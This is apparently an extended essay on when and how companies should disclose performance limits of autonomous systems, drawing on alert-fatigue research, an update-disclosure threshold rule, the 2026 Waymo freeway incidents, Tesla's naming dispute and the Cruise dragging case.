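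A small limit can become material if it contradicts an earlier claim. If a company promised in its brochure that its robots always give way to beds, a hospital may have stopped sending someone ahead to clear the corridor. The company then has to correct the brochure, even if the robots very rarely fail to give way.

No formula combines the four considerations. Multiplying severity by frequency is a reasonable start, but a catastrophic failure should be disclosed even if it is rare. If a radiotherapy program gave a fatal dose once in a million treatments, every hospital using it would need to know.

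### The cost of too many warnings

The best evidence on over-warning comes from medicine. Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues reviewed studies of prescribing software in 2006 and found that clinicians overrode between 49 and 96 per cent of its drug safety alerts. In 2017, Jessica Ancker and colleagues found that primary care clinicians became 30 per cent less likely to accept a reminder with each additional one they received during a patient's visit. Acceptance also fell as the share of repeated reminders rose.

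Written warnings accumulate too. In 2011, Jon Duke and colleagues counted the side effects on more than 5,000 US drug labels and found an average of about 70 per label and a maximum of 525. Manufacturers have a legal reason to add side effects and little reason to remove them, so the lists grow until few doctors can use them.

False alarms may also lead to deaths among the general public. In a 2009 study, Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found that US tornadoes killed more people in areas where a larger share of past warnings had been false. An increase of one standard deviation in that share was associated with 12 to 29 per cent more deaths. The study can't show directly that people ignored the warnings, but that is the most likely explanation.

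Many of the drug-alert overrides were justified, because the doctor already knew about the interaction and had decided to accept it. An alert that interrupts a prescription is also different from a notice that arrives twice a year. The evidence is strongest against warnings that are repetitive, false or irrelevant to the person receiving them, and a company can cut those warnings without hiding any serious limit.

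### A threshold for disclosing updates

Updates make the choice harder because they are frequent and most of them are improvements. Ferrario and Hatherley turn their idea of a disclosure threshold into a precise rule for which updates to disclose. They want to solve "update opacity", where users can't tell why an update has changed the system's output. This can happen because nobody recorded the relevant information, because it is in a technical file that a doctor has no time to open, or because the doctor opens the file but can't use what it contains.

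The EU AI Act deals with only part of this. A provider must have a high-risk system assessed again after a "substantial modification", which includes a change to the system's intended purpose or an unplanned change that affects its compliance. Changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment don't count. So a provider can retrain a hospital program every month within its permitted bounds, and the program can behave quite differently by the end of the year. The developer's engineers will probably notice, since they routinely compare versions and watch for shifts in the data, but they record the results for other engineers.

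Ferrario and Hatherley start with a *trustworthiness profile*, a list of the qualities the system needs to work properly, each paired with a way of measuring it. The list might include accuracy, stability when the data shift, security and effective human oversight. The measurements at any time *t* form a list of numbers, *m*(*t*).

A second function sorts these measurements into a few *trustworthiness levels*. In their simplest example, accuracy is the only measure and the boundaries are at 0.68 and 0.9. A system that slips from 0.95 to 0.92 stays at the top level. If it falls below 0.9, it drops a level and the company has to escalate the matter, for instance by restoring the old version or seeking a new assessment. They prefer discrete levels to a smooth curve so that small fluctuations don't keep triggering reassessment. A system whose accuracy hovers around 0.9 would still cross the boundary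 repeatedly, so in practice a company would need a safeguard, such as waiting for several bad weeks in a row before acting.

The disclosure rule covers updates that leave the system at the same level. The company measures how far the profile has moved since deployment at time *t*₀, and discloses the update at time *tᵢ* if

Δ(*m*(*t*₀), *m*(*tᵢ*)) > ε

Here Δ is a measure of distance, most simply the sum of the absolute differences, and ε is the threshold. The threshold has to lie inside the permitted range so that users hear about a change before it becomes a breach.

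Their medical example is a hypothetical program for emergency stroke care. It reads brain scans and clinical details, then recommends treating the patient on site, transferring them to a specialist centre, or monitoring and re-evaluating them. After eight months of use, new firmware on the hospitals' scanners changes the images slightly, so the developer retrains the model on recent cases. Overall accuracy improves a little, but the program now recommends transfer more often for some elderly patients with moderate symptoms, and its advice on borderline cases changes more often. Some invented numbers show how the rule would work here.

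| Measure (invented data) | At deployment | After the update | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC for all patients | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.01 |
| Share of patients over 75 recommended for transfer | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.08 |
| Share of borderline cases with stable advice | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.04 |
| Total distance | | | 0.13 |

At a threshold of 0.10, the developer has to disclose the update. Ferrario and Hatherley suggest a short banner in the program, giving the date and stating that transfer recommendations for patients over 75 may differ from before.

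They then imagine that a junior doctor who hasn't heard about the update wrongly keeps a patient under observation instead of sending them to the specialist centre, and the patient deteriorates. The developer can show that the program stayed within its permitted bounds, and the hospital can show that it trained its staff when the program arrived, but neither can show that the doctor knew about the change. Under the proposed rule, a record would show either that the hospital had received a notice or that the developer had judged the change too small to need one.

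### What the threshold leaves to judgment

The rule can detect only what the profile measures. If the developer in the stroke example had tracked only the AUC, the distance would have been 0.01 and the rule would not have required disclosure to the doctors. Ferrario and Hatherley accept that no single method determines the right measures, weights or threshold. They leave these choices to providers and deployers, who must justify them for each system and document the reasons.

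This gives the developer a conflict of interest. Each disclosure takes staff time and reduces confidence in the program, and with a threshold of 0.15 the developer could have avoided this one. The developer should therefore set the threshold before it sees the results. The doctors who use the program should have a say, since they know best how large a change would make them act differently. Where a mistake could kill someone, a regulator should approve the threshold. It would fit naturally in a predetermined change control plan of the kind FDA approves.

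Which updates get disclosed also depends on the baseline. Ferrario and Hatherley's rule compares each update with the version at deployment, which prevents a developer from making a large change in twenty small steps without telling users. But suppose the developer discloses the shift in transfers, the doctors get used to it, and a later update restores the original behaviour. The system now behaves as it did at deployment, so the rule requires no notice, even though the doctors' habits are out of date again. Comparing each update with the last version that users heard about would catch both the gradual change and the reversal.

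The rule doesn't cover limits that appear without an update. A program can get worse because its patients change, so the developer should also calculate the distance at regular intervals. When the developer discovers a weakness that the program has always had, the program hasn't changed, so the developer has to decide whether and when to disclose it based on severity, frequency, avoidability and its earlier claims.

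Ferrario and Hatherley haven't tested the rule in a hospital, and they list the effect of different disclosure designs on users as future work. The rule is still a better starting point than leaving each decision to whoever is on duty, because it requires the developer to write down in advance which changes are worth mentioning.

### When to disclose

A company that suspects a material limit can disclose it immediately, wait until it has confirmed the cause, or wait until it has a remedy.

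Early disclosure protects people while the investigation continues and may bring in reports from others who have seen the same problem. However, many suspicions turn out to be wrong, and false alarms make people less likely to heed the next warning. Waiting until the cause is known allows a more accurate notice, which can also cover similar conditions where nothing has gone wrong yet. But people don't need to know the cause to stay out of the way, and an investigation can take months.

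If a company waits for a remedy before disclosing a limit, it can give users something definite to do, such as installing an update. It also avoids alarming people about a problem that will soon be fixed. Waymo has sometimes reported in this order. It updated its cars' behaviour around school buses between 5 and 17 November 2025 and reported the recall on 10 December, in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Waiting does little harm if the fix takes days and the danger is small. But a fix that takes months leaves everyone exposed in the meantime, and the company may be tempted to keep saying it is nearly ready.

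A rough calculation can help a company decide whether to disclose a suspected limit before it has finished investigating. Suppose the company thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the limit is real. If it is real, it will injure two people during the month that the investigation takes, and a notice would enable one of them to avoid injury. Issuing the notice now would prevent 0.3 injuries on average, which the company can weigh against the harm a false alarm would do. Keeping the system out of the dangerous condition would prevent 0.6. Evidence well short of proof can therefore justify acting, provided the potential injuries are serious.

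A company should issue an interim notice when the limit is probably real, the harm could be serious and someone can act on the warning before a fix is available. The notice should give the date of the next update so that it isn't forgotten and left in force for years. If the people at risk can't protect themselves, the company should restrict the system's operation rather than rely on a notice alone.

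The Boeing 737 MAX shows how relying on a notice can fail. In October 2018, an automated flight-control function acted on a faulty sensor reading and repeatedly pushed down the nose of a Lion Air jet. The crash killed 189 people. Boeing had left the function out of the pilots' manual. In early November it sent airlines a bulletin on how to respond to the false readings, and the US aviation regulator made the instructions mandatory. The aircraft kept flying while Boeing worked on new software. In March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines crew facing the same failure used the cut-out switches, as the procedure instructed, but couldn't regain control. Regulators grounded the aircraft only after that crash, which killed another 157 people.

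Restrictions also have drawbacks. Robotaxi passengers kept off freeways have slower trips, and switching off a hospital program may harm patients it would have helped. Where it can, the company should restrict use only in the condition concerned. Waymo did this with the flooded roads, and it filed the recall before it had a final fix. In its letter about that recall, NHTSA (2026) required Waymo to send an amended report describing the remedy. US recall law thus allows a company to report a problem before it has a remedy, so a company should not delay disclosure because it lacks one.

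### Waymo's freeway driving in 2026

Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public in November 2025 and had to stop them twice in the following year. The dates up to June in this table come mainly from the amended recall report that Waymo sent to NHTSA on 2 July. The autumn dates come from press accounts of Waymo's later filing, mainly those by Rivers and by Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*.

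| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Cars enter freeway construction zones in Phoenix on six occasions |
| 20 April | Waymo begins a review, which leads it to restrict freeway driving |
| 18 May | Seven cars enter closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area |
| 19 May | Waymo's safety committee meets and restricts freeway driving again |
| 8 June | Waymo decides on a recall |
| 16 to 29 June | Waymo updates the fleet, resuming freeway driving from 25 June |
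| 1 October to 6 November | Eight more closed-lane incidents |
| 6 November | Waymo updates its software to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes |
| 9 November | Three more cars enter lanes closed with cones |
| 11 November | California's ban on Waymo's driverless freeway operations takes effect |
| 17 November | The ban becomes public, and Waymo confirms a pause in its other markets |
| 19 November | Waymo files a new recall without a final fix |

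In the spring, Waymo restricted its cars soon after each group of incidents, before it knew the cause. It was right to restrict them first, since a road crew gains little from a warning about cars that are no longer on the freeway. Transport Topics' *Waymo Recalls Robotaxis Over Driving Through Work Zones* reports that the company gave no details of the incidents when it suspended freeway driving in May. eWeek's *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall* quotes Waymo as saying that it restricted the cars voluntarily and "proactively notified state and federal regulators". NHTSA (2026) dates the recall report 12 June, four days after Waymo's decision.

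The return to the freeway was the weak point in the spring. The Bay Area incidents show that the April restriction had either ended by 18 May or never applied there. A warning would have helped road crews in California during those weeks, because the limit had appeared six times in Arizona and every car had the same design.

By October, Waymo had much less reason to wait. It had already declared that entering freeway construction zones was a safety defect, and it had told NHTSA that new software made the cars better at recognizing these zones and slowed them down when they might be in one. Each new incident cast doubt on that account. One might have had a different cause, but there were eight in 37 days. Waymo should probably have told highway departments and taken its driverless cars off freeways by mid-October, when it could have had about three incidents as evidence if they were evenly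 spread.

Waymo tried another update on 6 November, and three of its cars entered a closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame soon afterwards. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, says this happened on 5 November, before the update. But Rivers and Wilkins report that the recall filing gives the date as 9 November, and KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* also places it in that week. The later date is more likely to be right, and if so, the update didn't solve the problem.

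California's Department of Motor Vehicles called Waymo's freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety". KQED reports that the department cited repeated entries into active construction zones, despite the restrictions and corrections made after the events of 18 May, and a Waymo car that appeared to try to get past a highway patrol traffic break. The department's order applies only in California, but Waymo also stopped freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin. The six days before the ban became public mattered little to road crews in California, but crews in the other states had more need of the news, unless Waymo had already paused there.

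Waymo says that nobody was hurt and no car collided with anything in these incidents, and a spokesperson told Potter they were "largely isolated". *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the company restricted freeway driving in other markets to "evaluate our performance". Waymo also points to its overall record of fewer serious crashes than human drivers.

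Waymo's best argument would be that its cars made few mistakes for the number of closures they encountered. Human drivers also drive into roadworks by mistake, and if Waymo's cars passed tens of thousands of closures correctly that autumn, eleven mistakes might compare well. Waymo could settle this by publishing the number of closures its cars encountered. Even with a good rate, Waymo would still have needed to tell highway departments about the problem, because they could have done more to protect their crews.

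Waymo filed two recalls on 19 November, one after it had finished a software update to address the problem and one before it had a fix. *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (Claims Journal, 2026) explains that the first followed a collision in which a car obeyed a police officer's directions but something then temporarily obstructed the officer. Waymo had finished that update on 6 November, 13 days before it filed. The second recall concerns closed freeway lanes, and the interim remedy is to remove freeways from the cars' operating domain. Waymo continues to test on freeways with a trained specialist in the car.

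The interim remedy of keeping Waymo's cars off freeways protects road crews only until the cars return. In June, Waymo started returning them nine days after it began installing new software. Before the next return, Waymo should tell highway departments the planned date, what has changed, and how many closures the new version has passed with a specialist on board.

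## Informing users, bystanders and regulators in a form they can use

A company that has decided to disclose a limit still has to get the information to people who can act on it. Suppose a company runs delivery robots on city pavements and finds that they sometimes slide on wet ramps. The shop that sends its parcels by robot, a wheelchair user waiting at a dropped kerb and the city official who licenses the robots all need to know. They have different decisions to make, so one document is unlikely to suit them all.

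### What each audience has to decide

Users often decide within seconds whether to rely on the system or step in. The driver of a self-steering car needs to know which conditions it handles badly, what failure looks like and how to respond. Instructions can explain this in advance, but they don't reach everyone. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Driving with Partial Driving Automation Systems* (2025) reports that most drivers receive little or no training in these systems. Warnings during use are timely, but the car can give them only when it detects a problem. A car that doesn't recognise traffic cones can't warn its driver about them, so the instructions have to cover limits the system can't detect.

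Bystanders decide where to stand and whether to expect the machine to stop. The company usually has no contact details for them, so the machine is often the best way to inform them. For example, a robot could beep before it starts down a ramp. For longer messages, the company should write to organisations that can act for bystanders, such as a road contractor or a local group for wheelchair users.

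Fire, police and ambulance crews decide which route to take, where to park and whether to send someone to move a stalled driverless car. They need to know how the car reacts to flares, hoses and hand signals, how to immobilise it, and which phone number reaches a person. Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026) describes a letter that NHTSA's head, Jonathan Morrison, sent to the industry in July. He wrote of a "clear pattern" in which driverless cars entered active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances, or failed to respond to flashing lights, smoke and cones. He called this a "functional insufficiency", which is close to ISO's term for a performance limit.

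The letter didn't identify any incident or company, so a fire chief couldn't learn from it which company's cars ignore flares. The companies could tell the chief themselves. California's yearly update of the emergency plan is too slow for a limit discovered between updates, so the company should directly send the dispatch centre a notice short enough for crews to read at the start of a shift.

An organisation that operates someone else's system decides where to use it, how closely to supervise it and whether to accept an update. It needs a change note for each software version that lists what has improved, what has got worse and which old warnings no longer apply. The usual note for a phone app, "Bug fixes and performance improvements", does not help with these decisions. The change note should arrive before the update, while the operator can still retrain its staff or ask for a delay.

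To decide whether to permit a system, restrict it or lift a restriction, regulators need to know how many failures occurred and over how much use, how the company detects failures, what caused them, if known, and what evidence shows that a remedy works. The company should put this information in a technical file with the records of individual events. The file should open with a summary, since a small agency may have only one engineer to deal with a dozen companies.

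Researchers need data from which they can recalculate whichever of the company's results they choose to check. A public data page can give the number of failures and encounters by condition, place and software version. Waymo's safety page doesn't separate its results by software version. A data page should also keep old figures available so that readers can see what the company has corrected.

### How IEEE 7001 grades transparency

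IEEE's transparency standard, IEEE 7001 (IEEE, 2022), also treats each audience separately. In the draft that Winfield and colleagues describe, a robot reaches level 1 for its users if it comes with a manual explaining how it will behave in different circumstances. Level 2 requires an interactive simulation of the same material. At level 3 the robot can answer the question "why did you just do that?", and at level 4 it can answer "what would you do if …?" For example, an elderly person might ask a care robot what it would do if they fell. The draft leaves level 5 for users undefined.

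The levels for accident investigators concern records. Level 1 requires a device that records the robot's surroundings before and during an accident. Level 5 requires a standardised log of sensor readings, commands, high-level decisions and the reasons for them, together with tools for viewing it.

A high grade doesn't guarantee that users will learn about a limit. A shopkeeper could ask a level 4 delivery robot what it would do on a wet ramp, and the robot might reply that it would drive down slowly and stop at the bottom. If the robot has no information that it slides on wet ramps, this answer is wrong. A level 1 manual with a paragraph about wet ramps would be more useful. The user levels aren't cumulative, so a designer can offer the simulation instead of the manual.

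A system complies with the draft if it reaches level 1 for just one audience. Winfield and colleagues therefore think it is misleading to say only that a system complies, and want a grade for each audience. In their example, the maker of an imaginary robot vacuum cleaner for hospitals aims for level 2 for users and the public, level 3 for certifiers and investigators, and level 4 for lawyers. It also explains why it doesn't go higher for users and investigators. This explanation is probably the most useful part of the exercise, because the company has to justify what it leaves out.

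### Whether disclosure changes how people rely on a system

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice from an AI system and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) found that users over-relied most when their trust was 9 or 10 on the study's scale and under-relied most when it was below 5. A notice that only lowered everyone's trust would probably replace some over-reliance with under-reliance. A good disclosure should instead help people tell correct advice from incorrect advice.

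*Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) suggests that specific information works better than general information. Its 272 participants, all in the US, judged from a table of personal details whether someone earned more than $80,000 a year. After ten practice cases, each participant judged 40 more and learned after each one whether the answer was right. Most had advice from an AI that was correct in 80 per cent of the cases, and some also saw information about its accuracy.

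| What participants saw | Average share of correct answers |
|---|---|
| No AI advice | 78.0% |
| Advice only | 79.0% |
| Advice and the AI's overall accuracy | 79.6% |
| Advice and the AI's confidence in that case | 82.5% |
| Advice, overall accuracy, and accuracy for similar people | 81.5% |

Only the last two groups did significantly better than people working without AI. They also did slightly better than the AI would have done alone, so they must have overruled some of its mistakes. The overall figure of 80 per cent helped very little, presumably because people couldn't tell from it which fifth of the advice to reject.

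However, the AI was wrong in eight of the 40 cases, and the researchers had chosen four of these because the displayed figure was misleadingly high. In those four, people who saw the figure were more likely to follow the wrong advice than people who saw only the advice. In the other four, where the figure was suitably low, people who saw it were less likely to follow the wrong advice. Disclosing a system's limits inaccurately can therefore do more harm than not disclosing them.

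Disclosure had a weaker effect in an experiment reported in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026), in which 418 people in the UK assessed an AI that looks for skin cancer in photographs. Each participant received one of five introductions, one of which showed that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could greatly change the AI's prediction. Everyone then rated the AI's output on 15 cases.

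The warning didn't reliably change people's trust in the system as a whole. It affected their ratings of individual cases compared with the group given the least information, but made no consistent difference compared with introductions that only showed examples of confident or unconfident predictions. People's trust also didn't come to match the AI's accuracy any better over the 15 cases.

Ventura and colleagues conclude that the cases people saw affected how closely their trust matched the AI's performance much more than the introduction did. The set of cases accounted for about 31 per cent of the variation in this match, and the introduction added about 3 per cent. Part of this gap may come from the measure. The AI was more accurate on some sets than on others, so a person who gave every case the same rating would look well calibrated on one set and badly calibrated on another. In the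 raw trust ratings, the figures were much closer, at 6 and 5 per cent. The study therefore supports the claim that a brief warning has a small effect more strongly than the claim that experience has a large one.

Both experiments took place in a single session, whereas Nkusi, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments*, followed drivers over 9 to 13 days. Across two studies, 45 drivers each made five 25-minute trips in a simulated car that steered and controlled its speed but needed supervision. In the first study, the car handled the whole route reliably. In the second, it sometimes reached a limit and displayed a message asking the driver to take over, and the automation switched off four seconds later.

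Nkusi and colleagues found that these announced limits kept drivers' trust closer to what the car could do, sustained their monitoring and improved the way they intervened. The drivers also experienced the limits themselves, so the wording of the message can't explain all of the improvement, and the comparison is between two separate studies. The researchers also tested failures in which the car gave no warning and still appeared to be working. Although the car monitored where drivers were looking, enough of them responded badly that the researchers called their behaviour "alarming". Warnings during use didn't solve the problem of limits that the car can't detect.

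None of these three studies shows that a notice someone reads once will still affect them a year later. Nkusi and colleagues cite four-week road trials of older systems in which drivers became more distracted and took their hands off the wheel more often as the weeks passed. A company should therefore repeat an important warning when the condition it warns about is near, although people would ignore the warning if it were repeated too often.

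Disclosure can also reduce trust more than the facts justify. In a simulated driving study with 232 participants, *Improving Human-Autonomous Vehicle Interaction in Complex Systems* (2025) varied whether a driverless car explained its actions correctly. Wrong explanations lowered people's confidence in the car's driving and their willingness to rely on it, even though it drove equally well each time. If a developer announces the wrong cause for a limit and later retracts it, people may lose confidence in parts of the system that work.

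### Product names and the Tesla case

Even drivers who never open the manual know what their system is called. In a 2019 survey of more than 2,000 US drivers, IIHS found that 48 per cent thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel while using a system called "Autopilot", compared with 33 per cent or fewer for the names other carmakers used. *Driver Expectations of a Partial Driving Automation System* describes an experiment in which 90 drivers learned about the same real system under an invented name, either "AutonoDrive", with training that emphasised what it could do, or "DriveAssist", with training that emphasised its limits. AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System* (2020) concludes that subtle differences in such material can strongly influence what people expect, and that the material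 should be balanced as well as accurate.

California brought a case against Tesla over how it advertised driver assistance. According to the California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025), Tesla's website had advertised these features as "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" since May 2021. It also described trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat". The department alleged that this misled the public, because cars with these features couldn't operate as autonomous vehicles. In November 2023 it filed accusations that put Tesla's licences to make and sell cars in the state at risk.

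Tesla replied that the DMV had known about the names since 2014 and 2016 and had implicitly approved them by doing nothing. *Tesla’s response to the DMV’s false-advertising allegations* (Los Angeles Times, 2023) reports that the company also argued that the case violated its right to free speech. The complaint about delay has some merit because drivers were using these systems throughout those years, but the delay didn't make the names any clearer to them.

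Judge Juliet Cox held five days of hearings in July 2025 and found that both names were misleading and broke state law. Electrek's *Tesla avoids 30-day California sales suspension after dropping misleading Autopilot marketing* (2026) quotes the ruling, which places Tesla's choice of names in "a long but unlawful tradition of intentionally using ambiguity to mislead consumers". Cox proposed suspending Tesla's manufacturing and dealer licences for 30 days. In December 2025 the department adopted the findings but reduced the penalty. It permanently stayed the manufacturing licence suspension and gave Tesla 60 days to deal with the word "Autopilot" before it would suspend the dealer licence.

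Tesla had already changed the other name to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) confirmed in February that the company had stopped using "Autopilot" to market its cars in California, so it avoided suspension. Electrek's *Tesla sues California DMV to reverse ‘Full Self-Driving’ false advertising ruling* reports that Tesla nevertheless sued to overturn the ruling, saying in its complaint of 13 February that the department "wrongfully and baselessly" labelled it a false advertiser. Tesla also argues that the department never proved that consumers were misled. The suit still appeared to be undecided in December 2026. The IIHS survey partly supports the department because it shows that the name affects what people believe, but it doesn't show what Tesla's customers believed after reading the instructions.

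Buyers have found it harder to win as a group. In October 2026 a federal appeals court broke up a class action over Tesla's self-driving claims. Law360's *9th Circ. Decertifies Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' False Ad Classes* explains that there was no proof that all the class members had seen the same statement on Tesla's website about the cars' hardware. The drivers have asked the full court to reconsider. A company making an honest disclosure has the same problem, because it can't assume that everyone who knows the product by name has seen a correction on its website. Adding "Supervised" to the name shows every driver one important fact, but drivers still have to learn elsewhere which conditions need the most attention.

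### A model limit disclosure

The following notice concerns the invented delivery robot. The interval comes from the same calculation as for the hospital robots.

| Item | Statement (invented data) |
|---|---|
| Condition | The robot may slide when it goes down a wet ramp steeper than 1 in 15. |
| Rate | It slid 18 times in 24,000 descents of such ramps, or 7.5 times per 10,000 (95 per cent interval 4.4 to 11.9). On dry ramps of the same steepness it slid 3 times in 310,000 descents, or about 0.1 per 10,000. |
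| Consequence | A loaded robot weighs up to 35 kg and can slide 2 metres past the foot of the ramp. Five robots slid into the road. One hit a pedestrian and bruised her ankle. |
| What people nearby should do | Keep clear of the foot of a wet ramp while a robot is coming down. Do not try to stop it by hand. |
| What operators should do | When it is wet, use routes that avoid the 61 ramps on the attached list. |
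| Software | Versions 4.2 and 4.3. There are no reliable figures for earlier versions. |
| Not yet known | Whether the tyres or the braking software cause the slides, and how the robot behaves on ice or wet leaves. |
| Data and date | Data from 1 August to 31 October 2026. Issued 9 November 2026. |
| Next review | 11 January 2027, or within five working days of any injury. |

The company can adapt this record for each audience as long as the facts stay the same. The city's licensing office should get the whole notice and the logs of the 18 slides, and a researcher should be able to download the counts. A pedestrian needs only the advice to keep clear, which could go on a label on the robot. A dispatcher managing forty robots won't check a PDF every time it rains, so the operator should get the list of ramps in a format its route-planning software can read.

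A vaguer company might have issued this instead:

> Our robots perform reliably in most conditions, but in rare cases bad weather may affect their performance. Please take care around them at all times. We are always working to improve our software.

Hardly anyone could use this warning, even if all of it is true. "Adverse weather" includes a dry gale, which causes no trouble, and may not include a ramp that is still wet an hour after the rain has stopped. "Rare" could mean one descent in a thousand or one in a million, and a reader can't tell whether it refers to all trips or only to those in bad weather. "Affect performance" might mean a late parcel, so a parent with a pushchair has no reason to think of a 35 kg robot sliding into the road. People are told to take care "at all times" but not to stay away from the foot of a ramp, and operators get no instructions. The warning has no version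 number or date, so an operator that installs version 4.4 can't tell whether it still applies.

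## When information may be withheld

A company that warns people its robots can slide on wet ramps doesn't have to publish its braking software or the name of an injured pedestrian. But companies often withhold more than their reasons for secrecy justify. They could instead delay publication, remove particular details, or give the full record only to regulators and vetted researchers, depending on what harm publication would do.

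### Reasons for secrecy

Finding a limit can be expensive. If a company has driven a hundred million miles to learn which fifty situations confuse its cars, rivals could use a published list to test their own cars at almost no cost. Companies might then spend less on finding limits. This is a stronger argument for withholding than the usual one about protecting source code, since a limit disclosure needn't contain any code. It is much weaker if every company has to publish, because each then gets its rivals' lists in exchange for its own. A company can also withhold how it found the limit and how it plans to fix it, because people rarely need either to stay safe. Failure rates for each software version are a harder case. Rivals could use them to see how fast the company is improving, but users need the rate for the version they are running, so the company has to disclose that rate and accept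 some commercial harm.

Some limits could help an attacker. In July 2023, activists in San Francisco stopped driverless cars by placing traffic cones on their bonnets and encouraged others to do the same. Kevin Eykholt and colleagues showed in 2018 that a few stickers could make an image classifier read a stop sign as a speed limit sign. A company that discovers such a pattern should keep it secret until it has a fix, but can still tell regulators immediately and warn the public that its cars may misread altered signs. Most limits would not help an attacker. For example, knowing that robotaxis drive into flooded roads does not enable anyone to cause a flood.

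Crash records can identify passengers and victims even without their names. Lambert (2026), in *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data*, matches federal crash reports to local press coverage of fatal crashes, using details such as the city, the time and the vehicle. A company can reduce this risk by removing faces, number plates and vehicle identification numbers, and by giving only the month of the crash. Counts of failures by condition rarely identify anyone. If the danger is at one badly marked junction, the company can name the junction and leave out the dates.

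Lawyers worry that a candid disclosure will become evidence against the company. If so, a company that investigates thoroughly and records what it finds may be worse off in court than one that doesn't look. This is a reason to limit how courts use disclosures, but not to withhold them from road crews. In US courts, a claimant generally can't use a repair made after an accident to prove negligence or a defect, partly because companies might otherwise hesitate to make repairs. Legislators could give prompt disclosures of performance limits the same protection and leave the underlying logs available as evidence. A court may also hold a company liable for failing to warn if it stays silent.

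A company that reports more crashes than its rivals can look more dangerous than they do. Lambert estimates that Tesla files about 85 per cent of all US crash reports on driver assistance, but believes that its cars also drive more miles with such systems than any other carmaker's. Some rivals also learn of fewer crashes. Ford, for example, found out about a fatal crash in San Antonio from a social media post two weeks later, because its data programmes weren't designed to transmit crash data (Consumer Reports, 2026). Hiding the reports would make the comparison worse. Companies should publish mileage and explain how they detect crashes, and regulators should require the same detection from everyone.

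Some material, such as video of a crash, remains sensitive after editing. National statistics offices let approved researchers work with confidential records in a secure setting, and staff check the results before releasing them. Autonomous systems need a similar arrangement in which someone other than the company chooses the researchers and decides what they may publish. Outside reviews of AI models have the same problem when the developer decides which evidence to exclude.

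### Cruise and the dragged pedestrian

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the street and threw her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. The Cruise car braked but hit her as well, and she ended up underneath it. After stopping, it started to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet at up to roughly 7 mph. She survived with serious injuries, and the first driver fled.

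Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired, found that the car had misclassified the collision as a side impact. Pulling out of traffic is often sensible after a side impact but dangerous with a person under the car. Every Cruise car ran the same software, and in November the company recalled 950 of them.

Senior Cruise staff knew about the dragging by the next morning. On 3 October they met with the mayor's office, NHTSA, the California DMV and other officials. According to Quinn Emanuel, the law firm that Cruise hired to investigate its response, staff meant to play the full video and rely on it to show what had happened. Internet problems probably kept officials from seeing it clearly, and Cruise's staff never mentioned the dragging aloud. But the DMV said that the footage it saw ended when the car first stopped. It learned of the dragging from another agency and received the full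 video on 13 October.

Cruise also told reporters that its car had braked aggressively to minimise the impact, and kept giving this account after learning about the dragging. Its leaders were preoccupied with correcting reports that blamed Cruise for the first collision.

The DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and public service on 24 October 2023. It said the cars weren't safe for public operation and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise stopped driverless operations across the country two days later, and its chief executive resigned in November. In January 2024, the law firm Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, mistakes in judgment and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators. The firm didn't find that staff had set out to deceive officials, but Cruise paid for the investigation, so the firm's findings on intent deserve some caution.

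Three authorities then imposed financial penalties:

| Authority | Date | Penalty | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses passenger services | June 2024 | $112,500 | Withholding information about the crash |
| NHTSA | September 2024 | $1.5 million | Crash reports that left out the dragging |
| US Justice Department | November 2024 | $500,000 | A false report intended to influence a federal investigation |

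Cruise admitted the false report in an agreement that let it avoid prosecution if it met certain conditions. The penalties totaled about $2.1 million, a small sum for a company on which General Motors had spent more than $10 billion. Losing the permits cost Cruise far more. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, though it also cited growing competition and the expense of building the service.

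According to Quinn Emanuel, Cruise failed to volunteer the most important fact about the crash, the dragging, in its meetings with officials. They might have seen it for themselves if the connection had been better. Whether such an omission is illegal depends on what the officials asked and what the permit required. If the DMV is right that the footage stopped early, Cruise also did something closer to misrepresentation.

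The written reports were worse. The federal reporting order requires a company to describe the crash, but Cruise's description ended before the dragging. A reader would naturally have concluded that the car hit the woman and then stayed where it was, so the report as a whole was false even if every sentence in it was accurate. Under British law, making false statements and withholding required safety information are both offences.

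A reader who sees a black bar in a document knows that something is missing and can ask for it. Cruise's reports to NHTSA didn't show that anything was missing, so the agency had no reason to ask. A company with a good reason to withhold a detail should therefore say that it has done so, describe the detail in general terms, and say who has seen it.

### Tesla's redacted crash reports

Tesla openly withholds parts of its crash reports from the public after sending them to NHTSA. Lambert found that it had redacted 99.9 per cent of its written accounts of driver-assistance crashes, as well as nearly all the entries for software version and operating domain. GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota redact essentially none of their accounts. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two fatal crashes in which Teslas had stopped in live traffic lanes with driver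 assistance engaged. Tesla redacted the reasons they stopped, so other drivers can't learn from the reports when to expect a car to stop like this.

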